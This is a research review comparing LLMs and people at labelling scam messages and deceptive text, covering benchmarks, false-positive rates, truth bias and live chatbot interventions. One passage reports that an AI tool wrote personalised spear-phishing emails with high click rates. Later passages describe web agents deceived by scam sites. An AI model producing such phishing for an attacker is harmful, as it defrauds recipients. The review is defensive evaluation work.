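The largest test so far used 175,430 exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Lu and colleagues collected screenshots from r/Scams and three similar forums, filtered out pictures without text and emails, and joined screenshots from the same conversation. To imitate an ordinary user, they asked each model whether the text looked like a scam and allowed only two answers. They measured false positives on Topical-Chat, a public collection of casual conversations between people.

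Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the casual conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 4 Scout is newer and larger than Llama 3.3 but missed more than twice as many scams. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout both had fairly low false-positive rates. A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the casual conversations. Its training data were artificial fraud transcripts, so it may have learned to associate conversation itself with fraud.

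GPT-5 also returned no label for 6,149 exchanges, or about 3.5%, because the Azure service that ran it flagged the content as inappropriate. Dropping these exchanges would remove a group of scams that probably differs from the rest.

Only the fraud-tuned Mistral had a high false-positive rate, although Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs in general have this problem when detecting scams. The other three models appear to miss scams instead. Lu and colleagues also say that production spam filters typically keep the rates of both false positives and missed scams below 1%. None of the four models met both standards. Llama 3.3 met the one for false positives, but the legitimate texts in its test were very easy to recognize as legitimate.

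Topical-Chat consists of conversations about subjects such as films and sport. It contains no bank alerts, delivery notices or appointment reminders, so a model could score well by treating small talk as genuine and any mention of money as a scam. Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, recognised only 43% of the clean messages in the collection by Topcuoglu and colleagues. The two tests also used different prompts, and one offered "Uncertain" as an answer, but the difference in texts is much more likely to be the main reason for the gap between 43% and 99.5%.

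The scam labels are uncertain too. The researchers counted every exchange that passed their filters as a scam, but people often post on r/Scams because they do not know whether a message is one. Of the 1,270 r/Scams posts in the smaller study, annotators labelled only 716 as scams and 118, or 9%, as clean.

Suppose that about 9% of the large collection was also genuine. Out of every 1,000 exchanges, about 93 would be genuine and 907 would be scams. GPT-5 labelled 188 of every 1,000 "not scam". If these included all 93 genuine ones, it missed 95 of the 907 scams, or about 10%. Llama 3.3 labelled only 69 of every 1,000 "not scam", so it must have flagged at least 24 of the 93 genuine ones. Its false-positive rate on genuine messages that had worried someone would then be at least 26%, far above 0.5%. The true share of genuine exchanges is probably below 9%, since two of the other forums are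 for people who knowingly string scammers along. Still, part of Llama's lead over GPT-5 could come from a greater tendency to answer "scam".

Converting the screenshots to text introduced errors. Two of the researchers each compared 100 images with the extracted text and found it more than 85% accurate. The researchers also corrected spelling, reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed common words such as "the", but it is unclear from the paper whether the models received the text before or after this cleaning. The casual conversations were never screenshots, so they had no conversion errors. Garbled text could have hidden clues from the models or made the scams look suspicious for the wrong reason.

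Repetition and memorisation are smaller concerns here than with the old email collections. The most heavily templated scripts made up less than 5% of the exchanges. More than half of the exchanges date from 2025, after Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so the model cannot have seen them in training. It may well have seen older versions of the same scams.

### Korean conversations

A third study, *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026), tested models on Korean conversations, using police records that are not normally public. The scams were transcripts of real fraudulent phone calls. The genuine conversations were financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated calls from police officers to members of the public. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the conversations without being given examples, while the researchers fine-tuned four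 smaller models on the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Genuine conversations flagged, of 1,426 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 351 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 38 |
| EEVE 10.8B, fine-tuned | 99% | 4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 99% | 4 |

Gemini flagged about a quarter of the genuine conversations. The researchers collected these to balance the scams, so the test probably contained about as many of each. If so, Gemini missed only about 20 scams, compared with about 50 for GPT-4o, and was better in at least this respect. Its main fault was then a very low threshold for calling something a scam.

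Besides being trained on the task, the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on the same sources that supplied the test. The scams came from police files and the genuine conversations from other collections, so the models could have learned to recognise the sources, just as a classifier can learn to tell Enron's office mail from phishing. The simulated police calls make this harder because they resemble a common kind of scam, but they were only part of the genuine set.

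Fine-tuning did not make every small model accurate. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 86% and Llama 3.2 1B only 63%. EEVE and SOLAR, the two successful models, were somewhat larger, and EEVE's developers had adapted it to Korean. The result is good evidence that a police force can build an accurate detector for calls like those in its files, but it does not show how well EEVE or SOLAR would do on other people's conversations. BERT's poor performance on the security company's data is a reason for caution.

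### Newer models

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested newer models on real text messages or on cases built from them, with very different results. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) reports the better result, which came from an existing detector, SmishX, used as a baseline. SmishX uses an LLM to extract links and brand names from a message, visit the linked pages and search for the brand's official site before labelling the message. With GPT-5.4 as the LLM, it correctly identified 92.6% of the phishing messages, 99.1% of the spam and 97.9% of the legitimate messages.

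The collection contained 1,210 text messages. Adnan and colleagues first checked the 1,200 they took from earlier work and found 20 wrong labels. Eighteen were on phishing messages that the original annotators had labelled as legitimate or spam. In a set with fewer than 300 phishing messages, 18 wrong labels are enough to shift measured recall by several points.

SmishX did about equally well with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, which suggests that the look-ups mattered more than the choice between these two LLMs. But neither model was tested without the look-ups, so we don't know how much they helped. The detector caught false contact details when the message named a well-known brand but missed them for lesser-known brands, because it lacked the necessary world knowledge. Adding a step that checks phone numbers and email addresses corrected these errors and raised recall on phishing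 from 91.3% to 100%.

*FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the 699 cases paired a text message with the web page it linked to. The researchers based the messages on real ones but edited them to remove sensitive details. They hid the web addresses to test whether the models could judge the content without relying on a site's reputation. Many of the genuine pages asked for a login or a payment, as fraudulent pages do.

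The nine models caught between 64% and 90% of the frauds but recognised only 13% to 30% of the genuine cases. All scored below the 52.5% accuracy that always answering "genuine" would have given. They often treated an ordinary login form, or a page that failed to load, as proof of fraud. This was a stress test with edited messages, hidden addresses and deliberately difficult genuine cases, so its error rates do not apply to ordinary text messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 21% of the genuine cases here but raised only one false alarm in 60 simulated legitimate conversations in *Beyond Detection* (2026).

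No one has published a test of the strongest models available in late 2026 on a large set of unedited messages. The closest evidence is the GPT-5.4 result, but it comes from a detector with web access rather than a model that sees only the message.

### Which scams the models missed

The models did best on scams that follow a familiar script. Among the scams that Topcuoglu and colleagues sorted by type, o1 caught 120 of 121 package delivery scams, 83 of 84 fake invoices and 178 of 188 job scams. In the Reddit exchanges, fake postal and toll messages were among the types the models recognised most reliably. One postal script, about a parcel with an incomplete address, appeared 2,646 times in almost identical wording.

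Fake online shops were harder to detect, and o1 caught only 67 of 92. Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that these scams involve many links that the model could not follow. A fake shop can also describe its goods exactly as an honest one would, because the fraud lies in what happens after the customer pays.

All four models in the Reddit test missed wrong-number scams most, followed by romance scams. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of these conversations, which develop according to the victim's replies. Another explanation is that some screenshots show only the opening. "Not scam" may be the best available answer when the text is just a greeting to the wrong person, but it is a failure if the conversation has already reached a cryptocurrency investment. The published results do not separate these two cases, so it is unclear how many of the misses a better model could avoid.

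The figures by scam type are also uncertain. The researchers grouped the exchanges with software that clusters similar texts, then named the groups by hand. Their two sets of category counts don't match, and neither adds up to 175,430. Reports of romance scams rose from 2,050 in 2024 to 39,162 in 2025, which may be partly due to a change in what people posted or in how the software sorted it.

o1 caught 14 of 15 romance scams, which seems to contradict the Reddit result, but with so few cases, its true recall could easily be as low as 70%. Some of the messages may also have been easier to identify, because they were pictures that websites had published as typical examples of romance scams or came with an explanation from the person who had posted them.

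Seeing more of the conversation seems to help a lot. Adnan and colleagues built a second detector that reads a conversation as it develops and keeps a running summary. Using DeepSeek-V3.1, it caught 126 of 128 scam conversations, including wrong-number and romance scams, with four false alarms among 150 genuine conversations. To catch 94 of the 126, it had to analyze the whole conversation, not just a single message. The false-alarm figure is less impressive than it looks because 135 of the genuine conversations came from public collections of ordinary dialogue, and only 15 were designed to resemble scams, such as a colleague's real request for gift cards.

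A model can also recognise a scam and still put it in the wrong category. Kim and colleagues gave their models 3,746 Korean scam texts and asked which of seven tactics each one used. GPT-4o mislabelled only three of the 1,845 texts in which the scammer posed as a relative or friend, but 327 of the 501 overseas-payment frauds. Gemini mislabelled 162 of the 501, while the fine-tuned EEVE and SOLAR mislabelled five and ten. Both commercial models got all 50 examples of "voice spam" wrong, which suggests that they could not infer from the label's name how the Korean analysts used it. These errors don't mean that the models took the messages for genuine ones, but a researcher who used GPT-4o to count types of fraud could have badly underestimated overseas-payment fraud.

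### Over-flagging and missed scams

The type of error LLM annotators tend to make differs between tests. The table compares some of the results. The shares of scams caught in the Korean study are estimates that assume a balanced test.

| Study | Model | Scams caught | Genuine texts recognised | Genuine texts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcuoglu and colleagues | o1 | 92% | 58% | Real messages, some posted as suspicious |
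| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 93% | 99.5% | Casual conversations |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 99% | 75% | Consultations, everyday talk, simulated police calls |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | about 97% | 97% | The same |
| Adnan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with look-ups | 93% | 98% | Real text messages |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with browsing | 65% | 30% | Services with login or payment pages |

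The choice of genuine texts accounts for much of the difference. Models rarely flagged casual conversation, unless fine-tuning had made them worse, but they often flagged genuine messages that mentioned accounts, payments or deliveries. A test that uses small talk as its genuine messages can hardly detect over-flagging, so missed scams will appear to be the main problem. The choice of scams also affects the results, because a collection with many wrong-number conversations will produce more misses than one made up of toll and parcel messages.

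Over-flagging also depends on how much evidence a model requires before it answers "scam", and small changes in the input can alter that threshold. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Plus the same 699 cases with saved copies of the web pages, with the web addresses either visible or hidden. Hiding the addresses reduced the share of frauds it caught from 76% to 30% and raised the share of genuine cases it recognised from 26% to 83%. The model over-flagged when the addresses were visible, apparently because it treated any unfamiliar address as suspicious.

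Adding the two rates together shows whether a model has become better at telling the cases apart or has only changed its threshold. An annotator that guesses at random averages a total of 100%, however often it answers "scam", and a perfect one gets 200%. Qwen's total was 102% with the addresses visible and 113% with them hidden, so it was close to guessing both times. In the Korean test, Gemini's total was about 174% and GPT-4o's about 194%.

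The right fix therefore depends on what causes the errors. Gemini could already separate most scam calls from genuine ones, so a prompt that required stronger evidence might have removed many of its 351 false alarms while causing it to miss only a few more scams. For Qwen, a stricter or looser threshold would only have traded false alarms for missed scams, or the reverse.

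## How well people do at the same task

An LLM annotator's mistakes justify using people instead only if people would avoid them, and that depends on who the people are. A crowd worker labels a stranger's message for a few cents. A trained annotator has studied a guideline and practised on examples. A fraud expert has seen many similar scams and knows how they usually develop. The recipient may know nothing about fraud but knows, for example, whether they are expecting a parcel. Results for one group may not hold for the others, and researchers have tested crowd workers far more often than fraud experts.

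### Crowd workers

Crowd workers recognise most phishing, but they also reject a lot of genuine mail. In *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on LLMs, MTurk workers sorted phishing emails from genuine ones taken from the Enron collection. They recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by such services and 69% of those from another source, but only 39% of the genuine emails (the paper's count of 93 out of 250 gives 37%). Their recall across both kinds of phishing was about 74%. Adding that to the share of genuine emails they recognised gives at most 113%, not far above the 100% expected from guessing. The genuine emails may have been hard to recognise because 25-year-old messages between strangers at an energy company can look odd.

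People seem even more suspicious of text messages. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024), a paper on phishing by text message, describes a 2023 survey by Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum. About 18% of the participants fell for simulated scam texts, but 76.5% judged simulated legitimate texts fake. The paper suggests that most phone users may now assume any text is a scam. Someone who assumed this would never fall for a scam text, so the 18% figure alone is weak evidence that people can tell scams from real texts.

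The crowd workers who supplied messages to Topcuoglu and colleagues are harder to judge. The researchers asked them for screenshots of legitimate messages and received 857. They labelled only 376 of these "Clean", 279 "Scam" and 202 "Uncertain".

The researchers judged that a third of the messages workers submitted as legitimate were scams. If the researchers were right, the workers were poor judges. Some may have believed the scams, and others may have sent whatever was on their phones to collect the payment. But the researchers may have been wrong, because they had only the text, while a worker knows whether they have an account with the bank that wrote to them. The researchers had also asked for screenshots without personal information, so a genuine alert may have lost the customer's name and looked more like a scam.

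Both probably happened, and the published figures do not show how often. Asking each worker whether they had dealt with the sender before would have helped. How often each happened also affects the models' scores, because these 279 messages make up 22% of the "Scam" labels in the collection. OpenAI's o1 labelled all but about 98 of the 1,295 supposed scams "Scam". In the extreme case where the workers were right about all 279, o1 would have flagged at least about 181 genuine messages and been scored as correct on each.

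### People with a little training

The most detailed recent figures come from *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, published in September 2026. The researchers recruited 30 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant took a short lesson on nine warning signs and a seven-question quiz, then labelled emails to the staff of an invented company, Nebulon. ChatGPT 5.2 had drafted the emails under the researchers' supervision, in pairs such as a genuine and a fraudulent email about the same payroll change. The researchers dropped 23 emails with contradictory or unclear clues, which left 146 emails and 4,380 judgments.

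| Emails | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (69) | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Legitimate (77) | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| All (146) | 82.1% | 17.9% |

These participants missed about as much phishing as the MTurk workers but raised far fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on phishing and their accuracy on legitimate emails added up to about 164%. The lesson may have helped, but the emails were also different and the study had no untrained group for comparison. If 1% of emails were phishing, about 15 of every 16 of their warnings would still be false.

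The participants also seem to have relied on the same surface signs that models use. The researchers counted six features in each email, including links, urgent language and an external sender. Each additional feature raised the odds of a correct label by about 46% for phishing emails and lowered them by about 32% for legitimate ones. The researchers did not remove features from emails to test the effect, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a scammer who left them out would get more messages past people too.

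Participants had some sense of when they might be wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 on a 0–100 scale for correct labels and 70 for wrong ones. A platform could use a gap like this to choose which messages to review again, but it would miss many errors that people made confidently.

The researchers did not test an LLM on these emails, but they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It reached 96.5% accuracy, well above the human figure, but it was trained on about 130 labelled emails before each test, while the participants received no feedback on their answers. A single language model had drafted all the emails, so its wording may have differed between the phishing and legitimate ones in ways a classifier could learn. A simpler classifier, logistic regression, reached only 83%.

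The participants had only a few minutes of instruction, so they can hardly be called trained annotators. They spent about 65 minutes on the whole study, or roughly 23 seconds per email, and knew nothing about Nebulon's staff or routines. A moderator with weeks of practice and regular feedback would probably do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

### Fraud experts

Studies of scam detection rarely measure experts' accuracy, because they use the experts' own labels as the correct answers. Experts scored against those labels would be counted as right every time, even when the text isn't enough to tell whether the message is a scam.

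When other researchers recheck such labels, they find mistakes. Adnan and colleagues found 18 mislabelled phishing messages, which puts the original annotators' recall below 94%. The detector using GPT-5.4 had similar recall on the corrected labels, at 92.6%. The comparison is rough because the detector could search the web and the recheck may have missed some errors.

Experts may be better than models at recognising when they cannot classify a message. Topcuoglu and colleagues' expert annotators marked 29% of all the messages "Uncertain", and o1 gave that label to only 23% of those. But nobody traced the senders, so we don't know how many of the messages were truly impossible to classify. The annotators also had an advantage, because the main prompt did not tell the models what "Uncertain" meant.

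Much of an expert's advantage may come from being able to investigate. The specialists Wash interviewed had caught phishing in their own inboxes, where they knew the senders and could look for technical evidence. An expert given only the text faces the same minimum error rate as everyone else. To find out whether expertise itself helps, researchers would need to use messages with known senders and give experts and LLMs the same chance to look things up.

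### Recipients reading their own mail

Recipients know things that no annotator can find in the text, but a scammer may know some of them too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities. One group received an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked the link. Another received an email written by human experts that offered research work, and 54% clicked. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person's interests and wrote a personalized email. The click rates were 54% when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person could correct its work.

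About 40% of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details made them trust the email. Knowing that no parcel is due protects a recipient from a parcel scam. But a researcher has a reason to believe an offer about their own field, and an annotator who knew nothing about the researcher might be more suspicious.

Heiding and colleagues also tested models on phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models when they ran the tests in 2024, rated how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones, while GPT-4o did much worse. With so few legitimate emails, Claude's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 15%.

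The results for Claude and the recipients measure different things, although Claude appears to have done much better. A recipient "detected" an email by not clicking its link. The click rates imply that about 57 people did not click, and 41 of them also did not claim their participation reward within a week. Many of them may never have seen the email. Recipients who did see it had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, and nobody had asked them to look for fraud.

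Claude, by contrast, was asked about suspicion. In a smaller test on 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues asked five models either to describe an email's intention or to rate how suspicious it was. The models caught more phishing when asked about suspicion, but Mistral Large then also flagged many of the legitimate emails. People would presumably also become more alert if asked the same question, so part of the gap between Claude and the recipients comes from the instructions.

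The published rates imply that Claude missed ten phishing emails, all of them among the 53 everyday ones from public databases. It caught all nine that experts had written and all 301 that LLMs had written. The kinds of email that Claude always caught fooled more than half of their recipients, whereas only 12% clicked in the everyday kind. People and models may therefore have different weaknesses, although the 12% comes from a single email and no recipient saw the ten that Claude missed. The LLMs had also written their emails from similar instructions, so recognising one may have been much like recognising the rest.

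### Advising on the same investments

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Seven models and 1,201 members of the public had the same task of advising an investor who described an opportunity and asked what they thought. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Six of the twelve opportunities were frauds, with returns that ranged from implausible to mathematically impossible. Three were risky but legal, and three were ordinary funds. The table shows how often the advisers endorsed each kind.

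| Opportunity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 13–14% | 0% |
| Risky but legal | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary fund | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The models could evidently tell the frauds from the ordinary funds and were just reluctant to recommend an investment. On a scale from 0 to 5, the strength of their warnings averaged about 4.6 for the frauds and close to zero for the ordinary funds. The 44.1% in the last row does not imply a false-positive rate of 56%, because a model can decline to endorse a fund without calling it a scam.

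The people's mistakes are harder to explain. More than three quarters of the participants scored 4 or 5 on the study's financial literacy scale, and they had no money at stake. Their willingness to endorse frauds hardly changed when the investor sounded enthusiastic, so they were not simply trying to please the investor.

When the investor argued back, 16–26% of people reported that they had stopped warning, depending on the type of fraud and the investor's initial tone. The rate for the models was 0–8%. Part of this difference may be due to people's lack of effort, since about 29% of them wrote nothing usable at this stage. An LLM scored the usable answers and classed only 4–12% of people advising an enthusiastic investor as having dropped the warning. Among the models, GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by an average of 2.3 points after one round of pressure, while Claude's and Gemini's became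 slightly stronger.

The models gave better warnings than ordinary people on these cases. But the frauds still had their warning signs, and no model endorsed any of them at the first consultation, so the experiment cannot show whether people catch frauds that models miss.

### Detecting lies from the words alone

Psychologists have long tested whether people can spot lies, usually with statements that contain no links or sender addresses. The average person relying on intuition does barely better than chance, as Pfründer and colleagues note when introducing their comparison of people and models as rewriters. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) write in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that professionals often do no better.

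Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on software that labels statements as true or deceptive. Across 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test with equal numbers of truths and lies. The classifiers' apparent advantage over people is hard to interpret because most had first learned from labelled examples, usually from the same collection as the test, while people in lie-detection experiments seldom get hundreds of such examples. Only 24% of the models in the wider review were tested on independent data. After allowing for other differences between studies, the researchers estimate an accuracy of about 76% on a different dataset and 81% under cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the collection it learned from.

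LLMs have not improved the results. The adjusted estimate is 79% for LLMs, 80% for simple statistical models and 83% for smaller BERT-family language models. People who score statements by hand for details and other features reach about 70%. Because such different methods give similar results, Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70–75%.

Many individual classifiers scored above 75%, though, so the average is not an upper limit. The lack of progress is better evidence for a ceiling, but it has at least two possible causes. Lies may leave few traces in text, in which case the ceiling is close to the best accuracy any classifier could reach from text alone. Or the reference labels may be poor, since researchers could fully verify whether the statements were true in only 12% of the reports. In 26%, they inferred it from something else, in some cases from the impressions of human readers.

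Wrong labels can produce an apparent ceiling on their own. If a detector's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the reference labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy on a two-label test is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The second term counts the cases where the detector and the label agree because both are wrong. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a detector that is right 80% of the time would score 74%. Even a perfect detector would score only 90%. The label error rate in the actual datasets is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the ceiling these errors explain.

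### Truth bias

Two annotators with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. In an experiment by Markowitz and Hancock (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people but had a stronger truth bias, the tendency to judge statements as honest whether or not they are. The models called almost every statement honest, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve such judgments by giving models passages from the research literature. They used 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged each statement with and without passages from the main works on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them, which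 is about how accurate people typically are.

The models called 32% of statements honest when given passages on the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details others could check, and 88% when given passages on truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people normally believe it. The passages shifted the models' threshold for calling a statement honest without making them any better at telling lies from truths, much as hiding the web addresses did for Qwen3.6-Plus in the test of scam texts.

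An annotator that calls everything honest is usually right where lies are rare, so truth bias is not always a fault. But the models Markowitz and Hancock tested remained strongly truth-biased even when given the proportion of lies in the sample, so a low assumed base rate does not fully explain the bias.

Truth bias also depends on the kind of text. In an earlier study, Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people's opinions about their friends but to disbelieve people questioned about cheating. This may help explain why models can be truth-biased and still over-flag bank and delivery messages. A model may have learned that messages about payments are often scams and that hotel reviews are mostly honest. People seem to have similar expectations, since the survey participants who judged real text messages to be fake showed little truth bias.

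### When only the author's belief makes it a lie

Many deceptive statements are also false, so an annotator can catch some of them by checking facts. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) removed that shortcut in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*. They asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth could write an accurate but deceptive argument that the Earth goes round the Sun.

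The researchers built three such collections, two in German and one in English, and called them DEFABEL. Because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, the participants in the two later collections stated their belief before and after writing.

Several types of model that had done well on other deception datasets performed near chance on DEFABEL. Common signs of lying, such as fewer references to oneself, were almost unrelated to the labels. LLMs, including the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, mostly answered "truthful". Asking models to reason step by step biased them towards "deceptive" instead. In their explanations, models often treated correct facts or personal opinions as evidence of honesty.

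A human reader would face the same difficulty, since the author's belief appears nowhere in the text, so DEFABEL is weak evidence that models lack an ability that people have. It does show that a model can do well on one deception test by learning patterns specific to that dataset and then fail on another.

This applies to some scam messages more than others. The toll text makes a claim that an annotator can check and asks for money through a link, so the annotator can judge more than the author's sincerity. The message asking Dana about tennis is much closer to the texts in DEFABEL.

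### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether people label deceptive text better than models, researchers have to give both the same messages and context. If recipients can use what they know about their own plans and accounts, the model needs those facts too, and people should be able to search the web if the model can.

People and models also need the same instructions. If a model is asked whether an email is suspicious while people are going about their normal day, the comparison mostly tests people's attention. The amount of practice should match too, since a classifier trained on labelled emails has had far more help than someone who has only taken a quiz.

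Letting people abstain can change whether they outscore a model. Suppose a person labels 100 messages, answers "unsure" for 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Their accuracy is 90% if the "unsure" answers are excluded and 72% if they count as errors, as they did in a small user study of phishing emails in *PiMRef* (2025). If the person had to guess on those 20 and got half right, their accuracy would be 82%. A model that had to label every message and got 80% right would outscore this person only if "unsure" counted as an error.

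The table shows how far three of the studies meet these conditions.

| Study | Same items | Same context | Same answers allowed | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
| NEST-Phish, people and random forest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the classifier trained on labelled emails |
| Powdthavee | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |

Powdthavee comes closest to a direct comparison between people and models, but that experiment tested advice about obvious frauds rather than the labeling of disguised ones. Markowitz and Levine compared their models with the typical human accuracy reported in earlier research rather than with people judging the same 700 statements. Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and crowd workers the same texts and codebook, but the texts were ordinary tweets and news articles.

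Reference labels made by experts reading the text give an advantage to annotators who share the experts' habits, and these will more often be people than models. Labels based on a record of who sent each message would avoid this problem. Genuine messages should also cover the same subjects as the scams. In the *PiMRef* study, the phishing emails were invitations to conferences or journals and the genuine ones were account-security notifications, so anyone who noticed this could have sorted them by topic.

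A fairly good comparison of LLMs and people would now be easy to run. The NEST-Phish emails, training material and every participant's answers are public, so anyone could give an LLM the same lesson and 146 emails. The margin of error on the model's accuracy would be about six percentage points either way, too wide to rank it against people if the scores were close. The model might also have an advantage on emails that another LLM wrote, or its training data might include the published answers.

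Individual answers would be more useful than averages because they would show whether people and the model make the same mistakes. If each mislabels 20 of 100 messages, they may have mislabeled the same 20 or two separate sets of 20. Each would catch the other's errors only in the second case.

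## Live conversations, web agents and deployed chatbots

An LLM annotator is always given a question to answer, such as whether a message is a scam. A chatbot that follows a user's conversation with a landlord also has to decide when to interrupt. A web agent, an LLM that operates a browser for a user, usually has no instruction to look for fraud. A model that annotates well can still do badly as a chatbot or web agent.

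### Interrupting in time

*Beyond Detection* tests the first role with 300 invented conversations between a renter and a contact offering a home. The contact always eventually asks the renter to upload documents and pay an application fee. Doing so would be unsafe in 240 of the conversations. After each of the contact's messages, up to five per conversation, the model lets the renter continue, suggests a check, gives a warning or stops the conversation. The last three count as interventions.

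An intervention is timely only if it comes before the message that contains the unsafe request. If the model first intervenes at message *t*<sub>m</sub> and the request comes at message *t*<sub>r</sub>, the rule is *t*<sub>m</sub> < *t*<sub>r</sub>. The rule is strict because it excludes a warning given straight after the request, when a renter can still refuse to pay.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five models, intervened in 231 of the 240 scams. GPT-4.1 mini intervened in 120 and raised one false alarm in the 60 genuine conversations. Qwen2.5 7B never intervened. All of Claude's and GPT-4.1 mini's interventions were timely.

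Each conversation came with official records, such as a staff directory and the registered payment site, so the model had facts that an annotator reading a lone message would lack. GPT-4.1 mini intervened in half of the scams overall, but its rate varied sharply by type. It intervened in all 60 scams where the contact and the flat were genuine but the documents or money would go to an unauthorised destination, and in only 60 of the other 180. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 59 interventions in the first group and 74 in the second.

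Some of the other 180 are hard to recognise as scams. In one, the staff directory lists the contact, Maya Chen, but the record for the flat assigns it to a different team. This could be fraud or an office mix-up. Suggesting a check would still have been sensible and would have counted as a success.

The researchers also wrote each case in three styles with the same facts: typical scam language, neutral, and polished and official. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 32.5% of the scams with typical scam language and 17.5% of the neutral ones. Style affected GPT-4.1 mini and Claude less. This comparison is better controlled than the experiment with GPT-4's rewritten scams, and it suggests that some models depend much less on alarming words than others.

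### Judging the finished transcript

The models intervened less often when the researchers gave them the finished transcript and asked for a single verdict, even though this let them see the whole conversation. Claude's interventions fell from 231 scams to 174, GPT-4o's from 133 to 67, GPT-4.1 mini's from 120 to 31, and Llama's from 58 to none.

Part of the reason is probably that a model watching live has up to five chances to intervene, and one is enough. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a genuine message with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is

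1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five messages and 64% after twenty. Real errors are not independent, since a model that classifies a landlord's first message as genuine will tend to do the same with the second, so the actual increase should be smaller. GPT-4o fits the pattern. It raised false alarms in 12 of the 60 genuine conversations when it monitored them live and in none when it read the transcripts. A false-positive rate that looks acceptable on single messages can therefore still cause many interruptions in a long chat.

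The comparison does not isolate the effect of having more text, because the two tests also differ in other ways, such as the live model seeing its own earlier answers. A correct verdict on the finished transcript may also be useless to the renter, who might have paid by then. The conversation detector built by Adnan and colleagues has this weakness, because it needed the whole conversation for most of the scams it caught.

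The live results did not hold for job offers, which the researchers tested in a smaller trial with 80 scams and 20 genuine conversations.

| Model | Rental scams, timely intervention | Rental false alarms | Job scams, timely intervention | Job false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 88% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0% |
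| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% | 96% | 85% |

Claude interrupted one in 60 genuine rental conversations but 17 of the 20 genuine job conversations. Qwen never intervened in the genuine rental conversations but intervened in nearly all the genuine job ones. Twenty conversations is a small sample, but differences this large are not due to chance. "False alarm" is a harsh term for some of these interventions, because advising an applicant to confirm an offer with the employer does little harm. Still, a model's false-alarm rate on rentals would not have predicted its rate on job offers.

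All of these conversations were synthetic, and the contact's messages were fixed in advance. The benchmark therefore does not test how well the models would handle a real scammer, who would change tactics if the target started asking for proof.

### Agents on scam websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what web agents do when an ordinary task leads them to a scam site. Scam sites disappear quickly, so the researchers built working copies of 363 reported ones, in 26 languages, and added 53 legitimate sites. They wrote 377 tasks for the scam sites, such as booking a rental or activating an investment plan. The agent started on the site and could click, type and scroll. The researchers counted it as deceived if it took the final step, such as confirming a payment, regardless of what it told the user afterwards.

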